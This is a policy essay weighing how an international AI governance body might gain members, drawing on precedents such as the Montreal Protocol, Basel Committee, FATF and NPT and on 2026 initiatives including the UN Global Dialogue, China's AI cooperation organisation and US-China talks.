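The first argument for a universal forum is that AI will change countries that do not build it. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue that most states lack the capacity to regulate frontier AI and will import rules and tools they had no voice in making. Both were involved in the UN's advisory body on AI, so they have some attachment to the UN process, but their point about capacity is hard to dispute.

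A universal forum also doesn't need to recruit more members, and no government can reject its rules on the grounds that a rival wrote them without it. The Soviet Union made roughly that complaint about the Baruch Plan.

The main drawback of starting with everyone is that the work goes more slowly. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) draws on a 2024 meeting of experts organised by the Carnegie Endowment and an AI governance group at Oxford. It concludes that worldwide political buy-in depends on including a broad range of participants, but that including more of them makes the work slower and its purpose less clear. This is the judgement of invited experts, and nobody has measured the effect. They had a good example in the IPCC, where representatives of 195 states approve the summaries line by line and a report typically takes five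 to seven years.

Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports, a slow one that governments help write and a fast one by independent scientists. The two reports can disagree without much harm, but rule-making is harder to divide this way because a company can't obey two contradictory limits.

Universal membership also changes what the members talk about. Before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in July 2026, its organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building is a sensible priority for a country without data centres, but a forum that spends most of its time on it will not restrain AI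 developers.

Some of the slowness comes from voting rules, which the founders can choose separately from the membership. As an illustration, suppose each member has an independent 2% chance of objecting to a proposal. Under a consensus rule, the proposal passes 82% of the time with 10 members, 57% with 28 and only 2% with 193. Real objections come in blocs, so the decline would be less steep. Majority voting avoids this problem, but a government that loses a vote may ignore the result, and a decision that the United States or China ignores would achieve very little.

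### A club that grows

A club can start as soon as its founding governments agree, and it can begin with only those that already see the danger in the same way. A dozen friendly governments can also share secrets about a model's capabilities that none of them would disclose to 193 delegations. This helps the club keep its technical knowledge current, because governments and companies are often least willing to publish the most worrying test results.

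Ho and colleagues warn that small groups could find it harder to enlist other countries later, which is plausible for two reasons. Founders write rules to suit their own companies and laws, and once they have trained staff and built tests around those rules, they will not want to change them for an applicant. The countries left out also have time to form a group of their own.

Chesterman and Hall want the universal forum to lead to an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, but they would let a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions and companies start building the agency without waiting for unanimity. They name Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as possible leaders. The United States and China would be indispensable in the long run, but could not "hold the entire process hostage" at the start.

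Such a coalition could do much of what Chesterman and Hall want from the agency. They want the agency to support common testing standards, collect incident reports and train regulators, but not to license every model. The coalition could not enforce a limit on dangerous systems, because the governments of nearly all major developers would be outside it.

They would reply that the real division is between governments and private companies, and that the US and Chinese governments also struggle to control what their companies build. But in June 2026, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). This counts against their claim, at least for the United States, because a government that can do that within days is able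 to bind its companies. Nobody knows whether it would do so on behalf of an international body.

### A deal between Washington and Beijing

The argument for starting with the United States and China is that they hold about nine-tenths of the world's large-scale AI computing power and make the strongest models. An agreement between them would therefore cover nearly all major developers, which even thirty middle powers could not do on their own.

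Other states have joined deals first made between a few powerful ones. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, after almost five years of failing to agree on a wider ban. About a hundred other states signed within months. France and China refused and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

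The Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with a small group, when the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967. Other states then bargained for changes, including an article on disarmament and an initial term of 25 years. India considered the treaty discriminatory, never joined, and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

Bank regulators moved faster from a small group to a larger one. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a joint proposal on how much capital banks must hold against losses. Other countries' banks needed to do business in New York and London, so those countries' governments had a strong reason to negotiate. By July 1988 a dozen countries had agreed on a common standard.

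None of these cases matches AI closely. The superpowers of the 1960s could each destroy the other, and the regulators of 1987 were allies. The United States and China are rivals, and one of them is several months ahead. The leading country may prefer not to sign if it expects to win. A two-country agreement also ends if either side leaves, while an agreement among twenty countries can survive the loss of a member.

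A two-country deal may also look like a cartel to other countries. If the United States and China banned training runs larger than those their own companies had already completed, they would reduce the danger but also stop a French or Indian company from catching up. Other governments might sign under pressure and then do little to enforce the rules, which would matter once their companies could build something dangerous.

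### How older bodies took in new members

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes standards for banks, is the clearest example of a body that started with a few members and expanded decades later. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of rich countries, founded it in 1974 after bank failures in several countries. It had 13 member countries at the start of 2009, then admitted seven more in March, including China, India and Brazil, and another seven jurisdictions in June. The European Union joined in 2014, bringing the total to 28.

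The Committee added members because its founders needed the newcomers. The 2008 financial crisis had begun in the founding countries' banks, and those countries' leaders turned for help to the G20, a larger group that includes China. Before then, applicants had wanted more influence for years without getting seats.

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 with fifteen countries and the European Commission as members. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends this precedent for AI. The task force had 28 members by the end of 1992 and admitted its fortieth, Indonesia, in 2023. Nine regional bodies, for the Caribbean, eastern and southern Africa, the Asia-Pacific and other areas, have also committed their own members to its standards, so more than 200 jurisdictions now take part in the network. The core group stays small enough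 to negotiate, and neighbouring countries do much of the work of assessing one another.

The IAEA combined all three orders of entry. Eight Western-aligned states, led by the United States, drafted its statute in 1955. The next year they brought the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil into the drafting, and then 81 states approved the text at a conference in New York. The agency was open to every state, but its statute could take effect only after 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada.

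They also gave those states reserved seats. Each year the outgoing Board of Governors designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, then the most advanced member of any region not represented among the ten. This fills 13 seats, and the General Conference of all members elects states to the other 22. The Board decides most questions by majority vote. An AI body built this way could admit 190 states and still let 35 of them make urgent decisions.

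China's own record of joining is relevant, because it is the outsider that a Western club would most need:

| Body or treaty | Start | Later size | China joined | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 1957 | About 180 states | 1984 | 27 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | About 190 states | 1992 | 24 years |
| Basel Committee | 1974 | 28 jurisdictions | 2009 | 35 years |
| Financial Action Task Force | 1989 | 40 members | 2007 | 18 years |

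The delays overstate the effect of being left out, because the government in Beijing did not hold China's UN seat until 1971 and Chinese banks mattered little abroad in 1974. But even the shortest delay is 18 years, and the best Chinese AI models are probably only four to eight months behind the American ones. A club that expects to recruit China eventually, as older clubs did, would enforce its limit without the second most capable country for as long as anyone can usefully forecast.

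### What latecomers got for accepting other people's rules

More than a hundred countries adopted the Basel Committee's 1988 standard although they had no seat on the Committee. They did so largely because foreign regulators and lenders treated compliance as a sign that a bank was sound. The Committee later consulted some of these countries, and in 1997 it drafted its core principles for supervision with officials from Chile, China, the Czech Republic, Hong Kong, Mexico, Russia and Thailand.

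The countries admitted in 2009 had a full say in the next standard, Basel III, which the Committee published in December 2010. But Basel III built on rules adopted before they joined. It made the definitions of capital stricter and added extra buffers, while keeping the 1988 approach of measuring capital against risk-weighted assets and the same 8% minimum.

New members of the Financial Action Task Force similarly gain a say in future standards, and their experts can help to assess older members. Countries that belong only to a regional body are assessed by their neighbours, which may make criticism easier to accept, but the smaller Task Force still writes the rules. These countries comply partly because the Task Force can blacklist them.

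Countries that joined nuclear institutions late were sometimes given privileged status. When China joined the IAEA in 1984, the members agreed to raise the number of board seats reserved for the members most advanced in nuclear technology from nine to ten. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had gone further and left a privileged place open for countries that had refused to sign. It defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, which included France and China, so both could join in 1992 without giving up their weapons. India first tested a device seven years after the cut-off, so it could join only by disarming.

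The founders of an AI club could leave a place open for China in the same way, by promising any major developer's government a board seat from the day it joins. They should avoid a fixed date like the one that shut India out, because the list of major developers changes within months. The IAEA's annual designation suits AI better, although members would argue over who is most advanced, and a revised benchmark could change the ranking.

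Countries that join an AI body late might also gain influence sooner than latecomers to the Basel Committee did. New Committee members could shape the rules only when the next standard was written, and the second version came 16 years after the first. If an AI body revised its thresholds every few months, a new member could influence them almost at once. Frequent revision would then encourage participation as well as keep the rules current.

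### What governments set up in 2026

In 2026 governments and companies tried all three orders of entry, several of them at once. The table shows the situation in early December.

| Arrangement | Who is in | Who is missing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led forum proposed by OpenAI (May to July) | No members yet | China, in the version for democracies | Proposal |
| Pax Silica (second summit in June) | 24 signatories, including the US and the EU | China | Non-binding declaration on supply chains |
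| UN Global Dialogue (Geneva, 6–7 July) | All 193 UN members | No state, but the US took part only at working level | Discussion, with one more session due |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (Shanghai, 16 July) | 38 founding states, including China, Russia and Brazil | The US | Treaty on cooperation, which China has ratified |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September) | The two governments | All other states | Talks, with no binding limits announced |
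| Paris Call (9 November) | Nine countries, plus companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | The US, China, Google and Meta | Voluntary declaration |
| Framework requested by Guterres (Bridgetown, 23 November) | Open to all UN members | Nobody has committed yet | Request, with a one-year deadline |

No arrangement in the table both includes all major developers and sets binding rules. Only the Global Dialogue and the US-China talks already include both the United States and China, and neither has produced an obligation for any developer.

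The Global Dialogue may not continue beyond its second session, which will take place in New York in May 2027, because the General Assembly has not authorised a third. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise contrasted this with the three-year mandate of the UN's scientific panel on AI. A universal forum is meant to let governments of the Global South shape the direction of AI governance, and some participants still saw the Geneva meeting as those governments' first real chance to do so.

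China's organisation has grown faster than any of the others. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve Asian states. Eight more countries signed two weeks later, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that 38 countries were founding members and that China had been the first to ratify, according to Xinhua.

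The global AI organisation is the only arrangement in the table that rests on a treaty, so it could in principle bind its members, but its purposes are broad. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that promotes cooperation and keeps AI beneficial, safe and equitable. Guo said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. The agreement offers help and requires little restraint, which may explain why so many states signed quickly. If China later wanted the organisation to limit dangerous systems, the only companies near the frontier in any member state would be Chinese.

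OpenAI's proposal changed from one audience to the next. In May the company wanted its US-led body to include China. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that in June AI executives discussed the idea with G7 leaders in Evian, and that OpenAI's Chris Lehane afterwards spoke of a forum for "the different democratic countries". At the start of July Sam Altman described a forum that would give its technology to any nation or company that took part and followed the rules. China could join on those terms, though Altman did not explicitly invite it.

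Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders set up after the 2008 crisis and which he once chaired. China belongs to the Board, so the comparison undercuts the case for a forum of democracies. The texts the G7 issued at Evian did not create the forum. Tanner and colleagues count nine declarations, including one on child safety, and note that the leaders did not mention the G7's existing reporting framework for AI developers.

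The United States launched a different club, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. Japan and South Korea signed at the beginning, the Netherlands joined in June 2026, and Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Belfield says Washington needs these four partners to control advanced chips. Pax Silica therefore brings together the countries that could enforce a limit on outsiders, but its declaration is about supply and growth. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

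States in the middle do not have to choose between the two camps. Brazil, for example, was a guest of the G7 in Evian in June and signed China's agreement in July. Such states could carry proposals between the camps, but they could also collect benefits from both without accepting limits from either.

News about the US-China track is harder to assess because the two governments have published little about it. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that, after a summit, the United States had announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. By November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) described a formal dialogue and an emergency channel.

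Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement.

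An incident channel is still a useful first step. Two rivals can share a warning about an escaped or stolen model without trusting each other much, and their officials get to know one another before they negotiate anything harder. But each side chooses what to send, so neither government can rely on the channel to learn what the other's laboratories are building.

The Paris Call included companies whose governments had not signed. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries on 9 November (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, and the text remained open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana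 AI. The Dutch version also added verification to the areas in which the signatories want immediate results.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent took part in the Paris meeting but the United States did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate", but the only government with direct authority over them has made no commitment. Google did not sign either. Expanding the Call into a larger club would mean recruiting the United States, China and Google, which would all be hard to recruit.

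Governments also sign some of these texts and skip others for reasons that have little to do with their content. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France was not a signatory. Seven weeks later, France hosted its own declaration on much the same subject. Overlapping declarations let each host claim leadership, but they also let a reluctant government point to the one it has signed.

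Guterres's request is the most ambitious of the year's universal efforts. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked for a framework within a year, with independent and credible oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the framework for almost all of the year he set. The summit's final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed shared regional pools of chips. As in Geneva, a meeting about safety led to requests for access, so a framework that every state will sign probably has to offer both safety and access.

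The G20 may be a better place to combine these efforts. After the Paris meeting, Britain said it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The group includes the United States, China and most of the middle powers that Chesterman and Hall name, and it is small enough for its members to negotiate. Its declarations are not legally binding, but neither are the Basel Committee's standards, which took effect because national regulators made them requirements for their own banks. A G20 standard on AI would need the United States and China to make it a requirement for their own developers.

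## Giving governments a reason to join and stay

A government can gain safety from other countries' limits on dangerous AI without accepting any itself. Economists call this free riding. Treaty negotiators have countered it by offering members goods, markets, money or technology that outsiders cannot get. Such an offer works only if the members control the benefit and a holdout government needs it. The offer weakens over time if withholding the benefit pushes the holdout to build its own supply.

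### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Under the treaty's text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16*, it could take effect only after at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of these chemicals in 1986. A government could therefore ratify early without fear of bearing the costs while most of its competitors did not.

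An AI treaty could set a similar condition based on computing power, but two-thirds would be too low. On Gomes's figures for the world's GPU clusters, the United States and ten small countries would meet it without China. Any condition above 85% would require both the United States and China, but either could then stop the treaty from taking effect. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force.

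A starting condition also doesn't give an unwilling government a reason to join. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a starting condition, but *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) finds that the protocol did little to change countries' behavior.

The Montreal Protocol gave reluctant governments a reason to join by restricting trade with non-parties. Under the 1987 text of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, parties had one year from the treaty's start to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. A ban on importing products that contained the chemicals was to follow. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-parties, and the current text extends that ban to every party. The parties also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned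 with CFC solvents, but dropped the idea after experts judged it impracticable.

Without the import ban, members could have closed their CFC factories and bought the same chemicals from new factories abroad. Under the ban, a factory that moved to a non-party lost its customers in member countries. Barrett argues that this made the threat credible, because members would have gained by carrying it out, though he reports that they never had to. According to Brack, negotiators later disagreed about the ban's purpose. Some thought it was mainly meant to maximise participation, while others thought it was meant to stop industry from relocating and attracted members only as a side effect.

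A state outside the treaty could escape the ban if it supplied data showing that it was fully complying and the parties confirmed this. The trade rules therefore gave governments a reason to cut their CFCs even if they had domestic reasons not to ratify.

The current text also treats a party as a non-member for any substance whose controls it has not accepted. A country that joined in 1988 and ignored every later amendment could no longer trade the newer substances with members. A similar rule would be useful to an AI body, whose members could otherwise accept only an old version of its limits and keep all the benefits of membership.

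### Why each new member made staying out more expensive

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country saves $30 million a year by continuing to use CFCs and loses $1 million a year in trade for each state that has joined the treaty. The country is $20 million a year better off outside when the treaty has 10 members, but $20 million worse off when it has 50. The tipping point is 30 members, and each country that joins after that makes staying out more expensive. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the same process in the refrigerant market, which shrank for non-members until they had little choice but to join.

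Without a trade ban, each new member weakens the remaining outsiders' reason to join, because they get more protection from a safer ozone layer without joining. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, models when governments ratify and allows for effects in both directions. Benefits that members give one another speed up a treaty, while benefits that spill over to non-members delay it. Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, fitted a similar model to the ratification dates of global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020. In their simulations, rules that make joining more valuable as others join bring full membership sooner. That result depends on the model, because nobody can test it by rerunning a treaty with different rules.

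This mechanism does not help a small club attract members. In the example, a country has no reason to join a club of 10. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because the ban could not begin until countries with two-thirds of consumption had joined.

The mechanism may also be weaker for AI. As more countries accept limits, a company in a country that hasn't joined becomes the only supplier of whatever the members have restricted. Customers can reach that company over the internet, and a regulator can't block a foreign model as easily as a customs officer can stop a refrigerator. Growing membership therefore puts non-members at a greater disadvantage only if members can keep their own residents from buying what the outside company sells.

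### Paying for poorer countries to comply

The trade ban put less pressure on large developing countries, which could make CFCs for their own growing markets. China and India stayed out at first and wanted help with the costs. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' compliance costs. It began work in 1991 with a three-year budget of $160 million, followed by one of $510 million. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

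The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 countries. Participation in the Montreal Protocol became universal when Timor-Leste ratified it in September 2009, 22 years after the first governments signed. The Ozone Secretariat's *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification* (2009) reports a total of 196 parties.

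It is hard to tell how much of this success the trade ban and the Fund explain. Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade (Dugoua, 2021), but other factors also contributed. Rabe (2026) notes that some large American companies were already patenting substitutes and expected to profit from a treaty that combined trade restrictions with subsidies. Barrett calls the starting conditions unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were the best placed to make the substitutes.

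AI has no equivalent of a CFC substitute, so a company told not to release its most capable model may have nothing as valuable to sell instead. The closest parallel to the American chemical companies is a developer whose models pass the body's tests, because it would gain if members barred models that fail.

A fund also depends on donors who keep paying. In November 2026 the parties met in Kigali to set the 2027 to 2029 budget for the Fund, which other negotiators treat as the model. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties agreed on $695 million, down from $965 million for the previous three years, and only $360 million of it was new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The secretariat calls the package adequate, but it is only about half of what the experts estimated.

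The closest counterpart for AI would be shared computing for poorer countries. At the price Scher and colleagues give for top-end chips, $695 million would buy about 22,000 of them, or roughly 150 for each of the 144 countries the Fund has helped. That would leave nothing for buildings or electricity, so regional centres would make more sense than national ones.

Donors would also have a different reason to pay than they did with CFCs. China and India could have become huge CFC producers, but most countries that need shared computing are far from building a frontier model. Their membership would mainly prevent them from hosting a compute haven and make the body's rules more legitimate, and rich governments may not pay much for that. China's new AI cooperation organisation also promises help with capacity and asks for little restraint in return, so a stricter body would have to offer more.

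### Refusing to sell ingredients to outsiders

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, restricts what its parties may sell to countries that have not joined. It sorts chemicals into three lists, and the restrictions loosen as the civilian uses grow:

| List | Example | Sales to non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Banned from the start |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Banned since April 2000 |
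| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and once a weapon | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies peaceful use |

The coming ban on Schedule 2 sales influenced the United States' decision to join. American chemical manufacturers told the Senate that staying out could cost them as much as $600 million a year in sales. The figure came from companies that wanted the treaty, but it gave senators who cared little about arms control a commercial reason to vote for it. The United States ratified four days before the convention took effect.

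These sales limits work well on a country that wants to trade in chemicals but poorly on one that wants chemical weapons. They have not persuaded Egypt, Israel or North Korea to join the convention. Syria stayed out for 16 years despite the loss of chemical imports, then joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. Wasil and colleagues add that Syria later broke the rules as a member and lost some of its rights under the convention.

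Belfield proposes a similar rule for AI chips, a Secure Chips Agreement. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. Each of these chips would have a unique identity and a registry entry. Later, officials would track who held each chip, carry out random audits and rely on security features built into the hardware.

The agreement could also copy the three lists, reserving the best training chips for members, allowing outsiders to obtain older ones with a certificate, and leaving ordinary consumer chips unrestricted. The middle list would be the weak point. An inspector can compare the thiodiglycol a factory bought with the ink it made, but a chip that ran a hospital's software last month can train a prohibited model this month, so a certificate would mean little unless someone also monitored the chips.

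### Applying the same rules to everyone who enters the market

Shipping regulators can enforce treaty standards on ships from countries that have not joined, without those countries' consent. Shipowners can register a vessel in almost any country, so a strict safety treaty could lead them to register in countries outside it. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, therefore requires parties to give the ships of non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than their own. When such a ship enters a party's port, inspectors hold it to the treaty's standards and can detain it until the owner fixes any violations. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate their inspections and share the results, which made it harder for substandard ships to find a nearby port with lax inspections.

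This is milder than Montreal's trade ban. A country can stay outside the treaty indefinitely and its ships can still trade if they meet the standard, so it loses only the advantage it hoped to gain by staying out.

Governments could treat AI models the same way, requiring every model sold in their markets to pass the body's tests, wherever its developer is based. The EU's AI Act already covers foreign companies that place models on the European market. Governments could impose this requirement without a treaty with China or the United States, and those with large markets would have the most influence.

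However, a port inspector sees the ship itself, while a market regulator sees only the product that a developer chooses to sell. The developer could sell a tested model abroad and keep a more dangerous one for its own research. It could also avoid strict markets, as the owners of some tankers carrying sanctioned oil avoid strict ports. Chinese developers that publish open weights would lose little revenue from a sales ban, because people download those weights for free. Restricting market access therefore works well against unsafe commercial products but is a poor way to find out about secret training runs.

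### Letting banks do the enforcing

The Financial Action Task Force gets non-members to follow its rules on money laundering by publishing lists of countries that fall short. In 2000 and 2001 it named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, and all had done enough to leave the list by 2006. Russia was on the first list in June 2000, came off in 2002 and joined the Task Force in 2003.

The Task Force cannot fine anyone, but it now keeps a grey list of countries under closer monitoring and a black list for the worst cases. These lists work because banks treat customers in a listed country as risky, so they check them more slowly, charge them more or drop them. A government can therefore face a severe penalty without any parliament having voted for sanctions. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that a grey-listed country's capital inflows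 fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

An AI body could list the countries that let developers train powerful models without testing them. Cloud companies, chip sellers, insurers and investors might then avoid data centres there. Such a list would be suited to deterring compute havens, because a small country that wants to host forbidden training runs needs foreign chips and money.

Blacklisting by the Financial Action Task Force would put much less pressure on a major power. The United States and China have never been on its black or grey list, although its assessments have found serious gaps in both countries' financial controls. Members decide on listings by consensus, and a listed superpower could retaliate against banks that complied. Blacklisting also puts little further pressure on North Korea, which has been listed for years and has few banking links left to lose.

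### Technology in exchange for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains the best-known bargain of this kind. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and get help with it, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate on disarmament. According to Finke, 190 states are parties to the treaty.

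India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three are believed to have nuclear weapons. Each wanted the bomb for its security, and help with reactors could not make up for giving that up. The treaty also let members sell nuclear equipment to non-members, as long as inspectors covered the items sold. The main supplier countries did not agree to demand inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear activities until 1992, and they exempted India in 2008. India therefore got most of the trade without joining, which makes the offer less persuasive to the next holdout.

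Helping countries with civilian technology can also bring them closer to dangerous technology. Fuhrmann (2009) found in *Spreading Temptation* that countries which received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially when they faced military threats. Some may have sought the assistance because they already wanted weapons, so it may not have caused all of the difference.

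Sam Altman's July 2026 offer of AI technology to countries and companies that follow his forum's rules has a similar structure to the nuclear bargain, with the advantage that access is easier to withdraw. A company can offer a model over the internet without handing over the weights and can cut off access within a day, whereas a country that receives a reactor keeps it and the engineers who learned to run it.

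The ease of cutting off access might also deter governments from joining. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to partners approved by the US government, which also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily in June. The US government would therefore control the forum's main benefit. A prospective member would have to consider whether it would lose access if it quarrelled with the United States over tariffs or a war.

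A government would also compare the offer with the open-weight models it can download. If the best of these are about four months behind, Altman's forum offers a four-month advantage. That matters little to a tax office, but it could matter a great deal to a team that protects a power grid, if the newest model finds weaknesses that attackers will be able to find four months later. Early access for defence is probably the most attractive thing such a forum could offer countries that do not build frontier models.

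The table applies the tests to the four benefits. The judgements are rough and could change with the next generation of chips or models.

| Benefit | Who can withhold it | Does China need it? | Likely response to denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States and four partners | Yes, for now | More investment in Chinese chips |
| Access to markets | Governments of large economies | Partly, for sales abroad | More sales at home and in non-member countries |
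| Frontier models | The US government and a few companies | Little, since its own are months behind | Wider use of Chinese open-weight models |
| Shared computing | Donor governments | No | Poorer countries turn to China for it |

### China and the chip offer

Chips are the only benefit in the table that China clearly needs and other governments clearly control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 without bringing China into any agreement to limit AI. The controls may slow China down, but they give it no reason to join an agreement, partly because Washington never offered to lift them in return for limits on AI. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that cut its CFCs could get its trade back, whereas China would still be unable to buy the best American chips even if it adopted the world's strictest AI safety law.

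The controls have also encouraged a rival supply of chips, though it is hard to say by how much. China set up a state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it was going to try to build its own supply anyway. The effort has grown since. In 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made an advanced phone chip for Huawei without the best Western equipment, and in 2024 the state fund raised a further 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chip-printing machine, though it had not yet made a working chip. The controls probably helped Chinese chipmakers most by bringing them customers, because many Chinese AI companies that had preferred Nvidia's chips now had to buy Huawei's.

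China may even refuse the benefit. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the American rules. A government that wants its own chip industry has reason to keep foreign competitors out.

Barrett warns that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe, partly because they hurt the countries that impose them. Chip controls, for example, reduce Nvidia's sales. In December 2025 President Trump said that he would let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The United States could instead have offered access to the chips in exchange for inspections.

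The longer the United States waits, the less the chip offer will be worth. As a hypothetical example, if a Chinese chip does 40% as much work per dollar as the best American one, access to American chips would let a Chinese company do 2.5 times as much computing on the same budget. If Chinese chips reach 80%, access would let it do only 25% more. Any improvement in China's chips weakens the offer in this way. If Belfield was right that China is years away from a chip industry able to undermine the controls, there is still time to make an offer.

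American officials would have reasons not to offer China chips. Chips used in a hospital can also run a military planning system, and China could buy them for five years, keep funding Huawei and then leave the agreement. Selling chips only to monitored data centres would reduce the risk, and Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any large group of chips. They also admit that their agreement would require the United States to give up its technological lead, which would be a large concession.

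The most valuable thing the United States can offer China is probably restraint in its own AI development. In the game that Aarne and Petrie describe, a country that is behind, with a 20% chance of winning the race, values an agreement almost four times as highly as racing. Chip shipments could compensate China for particular burdens, such as admitting inspectors, but they could not replace the assurance that a limit binds both sides. If both powers join, Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow, attracted by security and access to AI infrastructure, with economic sanctions in reserve.

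### What keeps a member from leaving

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, when it hoped to get Soviet reactors. In 1993 it announced that it would withdraw, then suspended the decision one day before it took effect. The next year the United States promised to arrange two new reactors and supplies of fuel oil in return for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme. That deal collapsed. North Korea withdrew in 2003, citing hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution, as Finke recounts, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

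To leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state need only give three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that justify leaving. It need not return what it acquired as a member. Many governments do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal, but that has not stopped its nuclear weapons programme. North Korea's earlier threat to leave had also brought it a better offer than staying quietly would have.

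An AI body should therefore prefer benefits that stop when membership does. A government that leaves loses access to a hosted model at once, and the benefit of chips fades soon after the last shipment. Downloaded weights are a poor reward for staying because a government can keep using them after it leaves.

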